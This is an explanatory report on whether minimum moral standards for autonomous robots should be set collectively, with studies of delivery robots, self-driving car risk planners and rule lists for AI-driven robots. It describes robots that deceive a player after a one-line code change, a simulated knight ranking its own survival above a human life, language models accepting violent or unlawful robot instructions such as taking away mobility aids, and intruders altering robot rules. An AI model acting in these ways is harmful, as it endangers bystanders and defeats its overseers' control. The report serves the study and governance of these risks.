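# Should minimum moral standards for autonomous robots be set collectively rather than by manufacturers?

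## What is a minimum moral standard for a robot?

A minimum moral standard, or floor, is the set of rules that every robot of a kind must follow, whatever else its maker or owner adds. An autonomous robot senses, chooses and acts in the physical world without a person approving each action. All such robots act on rules about whom to protect, whom to obey and how much risk to put on bystanders. Self-driving cars are one example. Delivery robots, another example, are knee-high wheeled machines that carry groceries and takeaway food along pavements. Cameras, sensors and GPS guide them, and a human supervisor steps in when one gets stuck. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* reported in September 2026 that the best-known maker, Starship Technologies, began in Estonia in 2014 and now operates in more than 80 cities.

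A robot's software can in effect contain a moral rule even if nobody wrote one down. For example, a delivery robot might meet a pedestrian on a pavement too narrow for both. If the robot carries on, the pedestrian has to step aside, perhaps into the road. If it reverses, the delivery arrives a minute late. If it stops and waits, a person who walks easily will squeeze past, but a person in a wheelchair may not be able to. Software that contains only the instruction "take the shortest clear path, and sound the horn if a person is in the way" already determines who gives way and who bears the risk, even if the programmer never thought about either.

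Companies have deployed robots that follow quite different rules. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours following delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. Pedestrians typically stepped aside or slowed down while the robot kept its course. When someone stood in the way, the robot honked or played a polite recorded request to let it pass, but it went around dogs, signs and boxes silently. One robot honked repeatedly at a man handing out leaflets but went around a barking dog. Since these robots could go around obstacles, making people move instead was at least partly a design decision. Cheon and Shin call the result "robot privilege". Their fieldwork lasted only two weeks, and their paper on the method, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), describes the findings as partial. Still, the literature review in *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports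 that passers-by also repeatedly had to make room in field studies across Europe, the United States and South Korea.

Starship describes the opposite rule. "Its job is to stay out of your way," the company's head of public affairs said of the robot in BBC's *Making AI delivery robots disability-friendly and 'cautious pedestrians'*. To follow that rule, a robot needs to know where people have to go. In 2019, a University of Pittsburgh student said that a Starship robot had blocked the only accessible entrance to the pavement and left her in the road with traffic approaching. Starship disputed that the robot had impeded her, but updated its mapping system.

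### Who makes the rules inside the machine

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines "robot" more widely than the definition above, as a programmed mechanism with some degree of autonomy that moves itself, handles things or positions them. The same vocabulary defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A draft of that vocabulary adds that autonomy comes in degrees, which matters because some robots have human backup. In Seoul, operators in ordinary clothes trailed the pavement robots and took over when something went wrong. This report still counts such robots as autonomous, because nobody approves their ordinary moves, but it excludes robots that a remote human steers the whole way.

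Three parties can shape what an autonomous robot does. The manufacturer, or maker, is the company that designs the robot and its software and puts it on the market. The owner is the person or organisation that has and uses the robot. The trainer is whoever teaches it how to behave, through examples, corrections or further training, before or after the sale.

The trainer is the least familiar of these. Starship trains its own robots. Its staff spent a long time teaching them to recognize wheelchairs and other mobility aids, but at the time of the BBC interview the robots still struggled with white canes, which are thin and which they rarely encounter. Other robots may learn from their users. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, argued in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that robots could learn social and moral norms much as children do, partly by observing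 what people normally do and partly by being shown and told. If a care robot in a nursing home learns this way, the nurses are its trainers, and perhaps the residents are too. A delivery company that builds, trains and runs its own fleet fills all three roles. A family may own a household robot and train it without quite noticing, but have had no part in designing it.

### How moral does the machine have to be?

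Talk of moral standards for robots can suggest a machine that ponders right and wrong. A floor asks for much less, and a scale from the philosopher James Moor is the usual way to see how much less. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes these:

- Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have good or bad effects, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
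- Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. A cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is close; a cash machine pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals. Neither machine represents a moral principle anywhere in its workings.
- Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information across varied situations, and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor thinks these possible but, writing in 2009, still some way off.
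- Full ethical agents make such judgements and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Every delivery robot is an ethical impact agent because it can knock someone over. A minimum standard requires it to be an implicit ethical agent as well, meaning that its design prevents certain bad outcomes. The standard can require the robot to brake for people without anyone first settling whether a machine could be conscious or could understand why running into people is wrong.

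Moor writes that to aim only for implicit ethical agents is "to be content with too little". Malle thinks robots must have at least what he calls minimal machine morality, as in a hot iron that switches itself off, but that this won't be enough once they make decisions that go beyond preprogrammed responses. Both objections concern how good a robot ought to become, so I don't think either counts against a minimum standard, which only limits how bad any robot may be. A maker could meet that standard with a simple braking rule, or with a machine that reasons about ethics and reliably brakes.

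Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes, however, that the line between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be a matter of degree. The wording of a rule can move a machine across that line. An engineer can build in "Stop before touching a person", and an inspector can test it. "Do not unreasonably interfere with pedestrians" requires a judgment about what is unreasonable, and if no human makes that judgment at the moment of action, the software must. A minimum standard needs only implicit ethical agents as long as it is written in terms of things a robot can detect and do.

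### Whose interest is "robot self-interest"?

Much of the worry about leaving the rules to the market is that robots will be selfish, which could mean favouring any of three different parties at other people's expense.

A robot can favour its owner over other people. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) describes a possible future in which robots broadcast how urgent their errands are, and asks what would stop a logistics company from programming its fleet to exaggerate. Exaggerating would speed up the company's deliveries and make everyone else wait longer.

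A robot's programming can favour its maker. For example, a maker could program its robots to hand control to a remote operator one second before an unavoidable collision, so that the records show a human in charge. This example is invented, but the maker has a clear incentive to do it because the operator would take the blame. The owner would gain nothing.

A robot's moral standard can also favour the robot itself. Luís Moniz Pereira, a Portuguese computer scientist, built a simulation in which a robot knight must cross one of two bridges to rescue a princess. *Should I kill or rather not?* (Pereira, 2018) describes the knight's first moral rule as "Choose the safest way", meaning safest for the robot. Its odds of survival are 70% against the ninja on one bridge and 30% against the giant spider on the other, so it kills the ninja, who is human. The robot has no wish to live, but it is self-interested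 in the sense that its program ranks its own survival above a man's life. Malle can therefore say that robots, unlike humans, will not be selfish if we build them right, but his claim depends mostly on that condition.

The interests of the owner, the maker and the machine can overlap. A robot that protects itself from damage also protects its owner's property, and a fleet that keeps pedestrians moving aside may help the maker show off a reliable product. Not every claim to priority is selfish, however. The World Economic Forum article argues that "robots always give way" is too crude a rule for automated wheelchairs and robots carrying emergency medical supplies. Behaviour counts as self-interested here only when it burdens other people to benefit the owner, the maker or the machine, so a robot serving a patient can deserve different treatment from one delivering lunch.

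### A floor, a complete morality and a single setting

People who object to common moral rules for robots often object to something more ambitious than a floor. One such thing is a complete morality, a program with the right answer to every dilemma. Pereira doubts that anyone could write one. When an interviewer suggested that a machine could calculate which decision brings the greatest benefit to everyone involved, he offered a case in which only one of two people can live: a doctor, who might go on to save others, or a young person with a whole life ahead. There is no simple, universal morality, he said, on which everyone can agree. Yet he also holds that moral software needs some basic rules that are never broken, and that designers should begin with clear norms for particular settings such as hospitals and nursing homes. These positions are consistent. People who will never agree about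 the doctor can agree that a robot shouldn't push a pedestrian into traffic. (Pereira's own example of an unbreakable rule is that when deaths are unavoidable the robot should minimise their number, which is a good deal more contentious, and a warning that calling a rule basic doesn't make it so.)

A minimum standard also allows robots to behave differently from one another, provided they all meet it. Suppose the law required pavement robots to give way to people on foot and in wheelchairs. One maker's robot could pull over early, another's could wait at the kerb until the pavement is clear, and a third maker could add spoken warnings for blind pedestrians. The rule would prohibit a robot from honking and continuing towards people, but leave other choices about its behaviour to makers and owners.

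Some questions, however, do seem to need one shared answer. In *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026), Maylin Tu describes a diner in Miami who watched two delivery robots block each other until one backed out. Two robots that meet this way will stay stuck if both are programmed to give way, or if neither is. They need a convention, like driving on the left, and it hardly matters which one as long as every maker adopts it. A minimum standard may therefore include a few uniform rules without requiring a uniform morality.

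### From one company's choice to binding law

Somebody always sets the rule, then, and the ways of setting it run from private to public.

At the private end, one company sets the standard. Britain is close to this position with delivery robots, since ministers were still considering a legal framework as of July 2026. Retail Gazette's *Co-op faces backlash over ‘dangerous’ grocery delivery robots* (2026) reports campaigners' complaint that the robots operate in a regulatory grey area. Living Streets, a charity for pedestrians, objects that they use pavements "with no authority". Councillors in Glendale, California, told the BBC that robots had appeared without warning and that at first they didn't know which company had supplied them (republished as MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*). A company that decides alone may still decide with care. Starship, for example, has a panel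 of disabled advisers, though it chooses whether to have the panel and whether to follow its advice.

At the next step, companies or professionals agree on a code of conduct, which public bodies sometimes encourage but don't require. For example, according to EU Reporter (2017), members of the European Parliament passed the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) by 396 votes to 123 and proposed a voluntary ethical code for robotics researchers and designers. The weakness of a code is that firms can decline to join, and those with the most to gain from pushy robots are the most likely to do so.

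Voluntary technical standards are more exact, since engineers can test a product against them. ISO (2024) has published an overview of mobile robots in public areas, and in May 2024 it registered a proposal for a further part on how such robots should behave on human pathways. Whether a standard is adequate depends largely on whom it is meant to protect. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* criticises a 2014 standard for personal care robots because it lacked requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. A robot could meet such a standard and still endanger people who never chose to be near it.

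Binding law is at the public end, where a company can't opt out and remain in business. Lawmakers may still disagree with one another. Florida's statute, *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (Florida Senate, 2025), requires delivery robots to yield to pedestrians on the pavement, while the D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives the robots the same right of way as a pedestrian.

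Collective standard-setting means that a body acting for the public, such as a legislature, a regulator or an official standards body, sets the minimum. An industry code does not qualify, however many firms sign it. Some kinds of public involvement do not qualify either. The Seoul robots ran in districts that the authorities had designated as test beds, under exemptions from ordinary traffic law. The government had helped to put the robots on the street but apparently had not required them to give way, and pedestrians did most of the yielding.

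### Three claims to test

The case for a collective floor combines three claims, which can stand or fall separately.

The first claim is that society should set the minimum standard collectively rather than leave it to manufacturers. This has some initial force because pedestrians bear some of the risk from robots they didn't choose to buy. It is also a claim about institutions, so someone could accept that companies choose badly and still reject it because they think legislators would choose worse, or too slowly.

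The second is that, without a minimum standard, competition would push robots toward self-interest. This follows the logic of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by choosing selfishly whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if none had. Evidence could refute this prediction. Starship's cautious robots look like a counterexample, at least if the company's account of them is accurate. Santa Monica looks like another, since the official who manages the city's programme told Tu that complaints about robots are rare. But Santa Monica has only one operator, so its good record is little evidence of how several would behave in competition.

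The third is that trainers and owners share responsibility with makers when a robot does harm. This includes both liability, the legal duty to pay, and moral blame, which may fall on different people. JD Supra, a legal news site, summarised the European Parliament's concern that the more autonomous a robot is, the less anyone can treat it as a simple tool of its manufacturer, programmer, owner or user. If a care robot learns from a nursing home's staff to ignore a resident who calls out too often, the maker built a machine that could learn this, the staff taught it, and the home kept it in service.

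## How are moral rules built into robots, and how easily are they changed?

All three claims depend partly on engineering, because the owner's wishes would hardly matter after the sale if nobody could change a robot's moral rules without rebuilding it. In practice, a rule is often tiny compared with the software around it. It may be one line of code in a program that supervises the robot, a few numbers in a car's planning software, or a page of plain English that an AI model processes before the robot acts.

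### A supervisor that predicts and scores

A robot can have a separate program that checks possible actions before its ordinary controller carries them out. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) built one for a robot that helps a player in a guessing game. The player walks to one of two large buttons on the floor; the correct button counts as a reward and the wrong one as a penalty. A humanoid Nao robot stood in for the human player and was not told which button was correct. A second Nao, the helper, received the answer at the start of each trial.

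About once a second, the helper's supervising program went through four steps:

1. It listed five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right one.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It inferred the player's goal from the direction of walking, and assumed that the player would follow any pointing. If the two robots' paths came within half a metre of each other, it assumed that both would stop there to avoid a collision.
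3. It scored each predicted outcome, once for the player and once for the helper.
4. If the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2, it made the helper carry out the best one.

The score comes from a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any distance into a number between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the predicted final distance in metres between a robot and the *wrong* button. Vanderelst and Winfield set β, which controls the steepness of the curve, to 10, and t, its midpoint, to 0.25. A robot that stops on the wrong button scores 0.08, one that stops 0.25 metres away scores 0.5, and one that stops a metre or more away scores almost exactly 1.

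Each action therefore has two scores, q_human for the player and q_robot for the helper. One line of code determines which of them counts:

- Ethical robot: q = q_human
- Egoistic robot: q = q_robot
- Aggressive robot: q = −q_human

Suppose the right button is correct and the player is walking to the left one. The buttons are 2 metres apart, the helper stands 1.5 metres from each, and if both robots made for the left button they would stop 30 centimetres short of it. (These distances are invented for the example.) The formula then gives these scores:

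| Helper's action | q_human | q_robot |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Point to the left button (wrong) | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Point to the right button (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walk to the left button | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Walk to the right button | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Under the ethical rule the helper points to the right button, because no other action scores 1.00 for the player. Under the egoistic rule four actions score almost the same, but walking to the right button wins by about four millionths of a point because it takes the helper furthest from the wrong one. The helper collects the reward and the player loses. Under the aggressive rule the minus sign makes the player's worst outcomes score highest, so the helper has no reason to interrupt a player who is already losing.

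The real robots behaved in the same way. The ethical helper waved its arms to redirect a player heading for the wrong button and left a correct player alone. The egoistic helper went to the correct button whatever the player did. The aggressive helper did nothing to stop a mistaken player, but pointed a correct one to the wrong button, although it gained nothing by this. Vanderelst and Winfield had changed only one line of code between versions.

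Winfield concedes in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that this is "hardly surprising". Helping someone and cheating them require the same abilities, since in both cases the robot has to predict what the person will do and what each action will lead to. A maker who has built a good helper has therefore already built most of a good swindler. The trials were also very simple. The player was a robot that always went where the helper pointed, so the trials don't show how well the helper would have served a person. The change took only one line partly because the program separated prediction from scoring, and that separation would also help an honest inspector find the rule.

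### Weighing risk in a self-driving car

Planning software for self-driving cars can contain the same choice between scores, though spread over several numbers. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner from Munich that generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to each road user. The planner sets aside any path above a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better one exists. The car then takes the path with the lowest total score for risk, discomfort and slow progress, and the planner repeats the process a moment later.

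Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner estimates harm from the speeds and masses of the two parties and from the angle and area of impact, using a statistical model of American crash records. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the formula assigns 94% of the sudden change in speed to the cyclist and 6% to the car, because the car is so much heavier. By design, the model excludes age, gender and damage to property.

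The part of the cost that deals with risk combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- J_B, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle, is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between one road user and another.
- J_M, the maximin principle, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, scaled down so that remote possibilities don't dominate.
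- J_R, the responsibility principle, reduces how much the planner counts the risk to people who helped to create it, for example by breaking traffic rules. The reduction can never reach 100%, so the planner never ignores anyone completely.

Each w is a weight, a number that fixes how much a principle counts. (The paper prints the last term as J_B, but its explanation fits only J_R.)

The weights can determine what the car does. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely or swing out towards the oncoming lane. Passing closely puts a risk of 0.01 on the passenger and 0.05 on the cyclist, while swinging out puts 0.035 on each (again, invented numbers). A selfish planner counts only the passenger's risk, so it passes closely. A planner that minimises average risk does the same, since 0.03 is less than 0.035. If the equality principle, which penalises the difference between the two risks, counts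 as much as the average, passing closely scores 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 and swinging out scores 0.035, so the car swings out. But if someone cuts the equality weight to a tenth, passing closely scores only 0.034 and the car passes closely again. The company could still truthfully say that its cars apply the equality principle.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but risks to everyone else were markedly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

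The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because the harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They also had to leave out the responsibility principle, since the simulated road users didn't react to the car. Simulation wouldn't settle another problem with that principle. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing danger, and the car has little information to tell which.

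The equal weights were only an example. Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to set the weights and the maximum acceptable risk by social consensus, yet they also call user choice "an important requirement". These aims conflict if owners use that choice to protect themselves, and the paper gives some reason to expect that they will.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the Munich planner for estimating every risk from the car's position. A self-driving car might overtake through another driver's blind spot and cut in with a gap that its sensors measure as safe, while the other driver has no warning. Their own planner estimates the risk of each collision twice, first from the car's position and then from the other road user's, allowing for how predictable the car's movements are to that person. A selector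 determines which risk the planner minimises. The egoistic setting uses only the first estimate, the altruistic setting uses only the second, and the collective setting averages the two.

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios. Moving the selector from egoistic to collective raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped to let it pass. Across all the T-junction scenarios, the collective car covered only about 1% less distance on average, so it was delayed very little.

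Surprisingly, the altruistic setting gave the highest total risk. It put the car in considerably more danger without making other people consistently much safer. The setting is the driving equivalent of q = q_human, and it seems a worse rule for a car than for the helper in the game, since a car's own risk falls on the people inside it. As in the Munich study, the other vehicles never reacted to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about its movements, so the percentages may well differ on a real road.

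### Rules written in English

In 2009, roboticists explained why they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into a machine. The laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority, but they are written in English: "how the heck do you program that?" Some robots now run on large AI models that process both language and camera images, so engineers can give these robots rules in English.

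*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list of rules a constitution. The list precedes every request to the model, which then has to answer whether a proposed instruction violates it. If the model answers yes, the robot should refuse.

The team at Google DeepMind had AI models write most of its rules. Given a photograph of an ordinary home or office, a model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, which an image generator then added. The model wrote harmless and harmful instructions for the new scene, along with a rule against the harmful ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Another procedure merged thousands of these rules into shorter lists. Finally, a model searched for cases in which a rule would give a bad result and amended the rule. For example,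 Asimov's first law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some questions come from edited photographs, some from American hospitals' injury reports, and others from moral dilemmas and science fiction. The evaluation set has 2,273 actions and instructions, with human labels for 1,140. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that agree with the human ones. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on Gemini 1.5 Pro, each in a normal mode and in a stress test that reversed the model's own standards of good and bad. Four of the results show the pattern:

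| Rules given to the model | Normal | Standards reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 AI-written rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 128 AI-written rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is an average of the two modes, and most of the improvement comes from the stress test. In normal use, the best of these constitutions added only four percentage points, and the list of 32 rules did worse than no rules. The comparison also somewhat favours constitutions, because the model without one had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a written rule.

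But the large gain in the stress test makes sense. Unlike a general rule to behave like a good person, a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" requires no judgment about what is good, so it still works when the model's judgment has gone wrong. The drawback of detailed rules is their length. The constitution with the best average is almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, which makes it slow for the robot to use and tedious for anyone to check.

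Changing a robot's constitution takes no programming. Sermanet and colleagues regard this as a strength, because people can review the text and adapt it to the place where the robot works. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a person is near, while a hospital needs robots that can keep working beside patients. They argue that a shared constitution would give different AI models a common denominator, but they don't propose one for every robot. Because the text is so easy to change, an owner could also delete a rule that protects visitors.

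Even unaltered rules don't guarantee the same behaviour in every robot. When given Asimov's laws, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.6% on the injury questions, while GPT4-Turbo, another AI model, scored 92.0%. In a live demonstration, Gemini objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. An inspector therefore has to test the robot as well as read its rules.

### How well do these robots judge danger?

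AI models are much better at recognising danger in words than at staying within a robot's physical limits. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested both with a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. In written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. Another part of the test gave models a picture and a limit, such as carrying no more than 10 kilograms per arm and never lifting more than 20, and asked them to point to the objects the robot could lift. Violation rates on questions of this kind ranged from 38.6% to 75%. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better, but the gap shows why a robot can pass a written safety test and still lift something it shouldn't.

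In July 2026, Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2 models and another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the AI model that plans a robot's tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that the planning model has to refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible and ask a human for help when it is uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planning model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models on separate tests of following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close, and resumed work only once the area was clear.

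These are a company's claims about its own product. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own governance scheme for robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic checks how an AI model behaves under test conditions but doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what that robot may do at a particular site.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested several highly rated language models for discrimination and safety in robot tasks. When instructions could be worded freely, the models accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful ones, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. A robot that does this on its owner's orders serves the owner at somebody else's expense, even if nobody programmed it to be selfish. The study tested language models rather than finished robots, and the models date from 2024 or earlier,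 so the results are weak evidence of how often today's robots would comply. They do show that obedience can be a moral failing in a robot, and that a maker has to build in the ability to refuse.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgments don't adequately show whether a model understands hazards in its surroundings and makes safe decisions. This criticism applies fairly directly to the original ASIMOV questions, since a model could recognise a forbidden instruction and still fail to notice a child walking up behind the robot. *EmbodiSafety*'s own benchmark has 1,092 tasks set at a single moment and 540 that unfold over time.

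### Three ways an ethical robot goes wrong

Winfield's article in Robohub sets out three ways in which a robot with good rules could end up with bad ones.

An unscrupulous manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits vulnerable users or gives it an advantage in the market, which Winfield compares to Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal of 2015. He thinks no technical measure would prevent this, which is hard to dispute when the company controls the technology. The threat to its reputation would discourage such a company, and standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, would help honest manufacturers.

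If a robot's ethics settings are adjustable, an owner or a support engineer could move them outside acceptable limits, by mistake or on purpose. Winfield proposes having no adjustable ethics settings, which would rule out the user choice that Geisslinger and colleagues want and that some people regard as an owner's right. It would also leave the rules entirely to the manufacturer, so protecting the public from careless owners would mean relying more heavily on manufacturers to be honest. A compromise would be to let owners adjust the robot only within limits that they can't change, though somebody would still have to set those limits.

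An intruder may alter the rules. Winfield considers this the most serious danger, because one intrusion could affect an entire fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, as would requiring the robot to verify its rules with a secure server, but he doubts that either would stop the most determined attackers. Sermanet and colleagues suggest another defence, a separate AI model that checks each command before the robot carries it out. They tested this on seven driving situations in which the main model had already produced a dangerous command, and with some constitutions the checking model caught all seven. The sample was very small, and the test assumed that nobody had also tampered with the checking model.

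Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing unethical robots is "beyond the scope of engineering" and will need regulation and legislation. Their argument applies best to dishonest makers, because a regulator can demand to inspect and test a robot without the company's consent. It is weaker for intruders, who are already breaking the law. To stop them, legislation can mostly require makers to protect their robots properly, which is an engineering problem.

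By 2018 Winfield had come to doubt whether driverless cars and other safety-critical robots should make explicit ethical decisions at all, even under strong governance. He thinks concentrating a robot's behaviour in a few rules makes it uniquely vulnerable. In the Munich simulations, however, the standard planner, which had no ethical principles for anyone to corrupt, exposed every group of road users to higher risks than the ethical planner did.

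## Why might competition make robots selfish?

A maker can turn a helpful robot into a self-serving one by editing one line of code, and its customers may give it a reason to. A person can want every car to minimise harm to everybody and still be slightly safer in one that puts its own passengers first. If owners are free to choose, they could all buy cars that put their own passengers first and all be in more danger as a result.

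Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, two ethicists, made this argument about self-driving cars in 2016. They compared two ways to decide what a car does in the rare moments when it can't keep everyone safe: a personal ethics setting, which each owner chooses, and a mandatory ethics setting, which the law makes the same for every car. The common view at the time was that people wouldn't use a car that might sacrifice them. Gogoll and Müller replied that people should still want the law to require a harm-minimising setting, under which the car takes the action with the least expected harm to everyone affected. They argued that this would serve each person's own interest, because free choice would most likely lead to a prisoner's dilemma.

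### Two owners and two settings

In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben own self-driving cars that use the same roads. Each owner can choose a harm-minimising setting or a self-protective one, which puts the passengers first even if that does more harm to others. The table gives invented figures for each owner's risk of dying on the road, in deaths per million owners per year.

| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car is self-protective |
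|---|---|---|
| **Ana's car minimises harm** | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 15, Ben 8 |
| **Ana's car is self-protective** | Ana 8, Ben 15 | Ana 12, Ben 12 |

Choosing a self-protective car cuts Ana's risk from 10 to 8 if Ben's car minimises harm, and from 15 to 12 if his is also self-protective. Self-protection is therefore her dominant choice, meaning she does better with it whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben, so both choose it and face a risk of 12, although each would face only 10 if both cars minimised harm. Neither can fix this alone, because an owner who switches back goes from 12 to 15.

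A law requiring the harm-minimising setting brings both of them down to 10. Ana doesn't have to be generous to support it. It would be consistent for her to vote for the law and drive a self-protective car until it passes.

Some owners would presumably start out willing to put themselves at risk for others. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović summarises Gogoll and Müller's prediction that these owners would notice selfish owners taking advantage of them and eventually become selfish too, leading to "a world in which nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number". Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should bind manufacturers directly to a standard that minimises harm to everyone affected.

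### When does everybody lose?

The argument works for a whole country of owners only under a certain condition. Let *b* be the private gain, the amount by which a self-protective setting lowers its owner's risk. Let *c* be the external cost, the risk that the setting adds for people who took no part in the purchase. For the moment, assume that all of these people are other owners and that *c* is spread evenly among them. If a fraction *k* of owners have chosen self-protection, the risks are:

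- Owner with a harm-minimising car: 10 + *kc*
- Owner with a self-protective car: 10 + *kc* − *b*

If *b* = 2 and *c* = 4 (again, invented numbers), a self-protective owner's risk is 8 and everyone else's is 10 when hardly anyone has switched. When half have switched, the risks are 10 and 12. When everyone has switched, every owner's risk is 12. Switching always lowers an owner's risk by 2, but once more than half have switched, even those who switched face more risk than if nobody had.

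When every owner has a self-protective robot, each has gained *b* and lost *c*, so all of them are worse off only if *c* is greater than *b*. If *c* were 1 instead of 4, universal self-protection would lower everyone's risk from 10 to 9, and a law against it would cause one extra death per million owners every year. A seat belt that tightens just before a crash is an extreme case, because it protects its owner without putting anyone else at risk, so there is no dilemma for a law to solve.

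The value of *c* can be smaller than that of *b*, but only if the required setting fails to minimise total harm. This can happen because a legislature can only require a setting that engineers know how to build, and that setting may be wrong. For example, a law requiring the altruistic setting that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated would have raised the total risk, and owners who evaded it would have made the roads safer overall. A regulator therefore needs an estimate of *b* and *c* for the particular rule it has in mind.

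The benefits and harms of a delivery robot's behavior are hard to measure in the same unit. A robot that refuses to give way might save its customer thirty seconds and delay a pedestrian by five. Measured in seconds, *b* is far larger than *c*. But if one pedestrian in ten thousand has to step into traffic, somebody has to decide how to weigh many people's seconds against one person's injury.

The argument also assumes that owners care much more about themselves than about strangers. An owner who gives a stranger's risk a weight *w*, compared with 1 for their own, will choose self-protection only if *b* is greater than *wc*. With the numbers above, that means *w* must be below one half. Many family-car buyers may well fall below that, but this is a claim about buyers that could be false. Owners above the threshold might hold out for some time. In this simple model, they forgo the same benefit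 of 2 however many other cars are selfish, though being surrounded by selfish cars may well make them resentful.

### What would manufacturers do?

Few people will adjust the weights in a car's planning software, but they will choose between cars, so the pressure falls on manufacturers. Bracanović quotes an example by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan in which two companies sell self-driving cars that eliminate 80% of road deaths. The remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians with one company's cars, while nine pedestrians die for every passenger with the other's. Buyers flock to the second company, and the risk to pedestrians gradually becomes unacceptably unfair.

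If there were 100 deaths before, each company's cars would reduce them to 20. The first company's cars would kill 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians, and the second's would kill 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians. The first company would lose sales to the second, however sincerely its managers cared about pedestrians, and would eventually have to copy its rival or leave the market.

This example has a different structure from the prisoner's dilemma, though the two can be easy to confuse. The total number of deaths stays at 20. Passengers gain 8 lives and pedestrians lose 8, so *b* and *c* are equal, and buyers as a group have no reason to regret the change unless they are also pedestrians. The example supports the prediction that competition would make cars selfish, but not the claim that owners would be better off if the law prevented this.

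Gogoll and Müller doubted that manufacturers could solve the problem by agreeing on an industry standard, because important carmakers are scattered around the world and a standard is especially hard to maintain when customers dislike it. Any company that quietly broke the agreement would attract customers from those that kept it.

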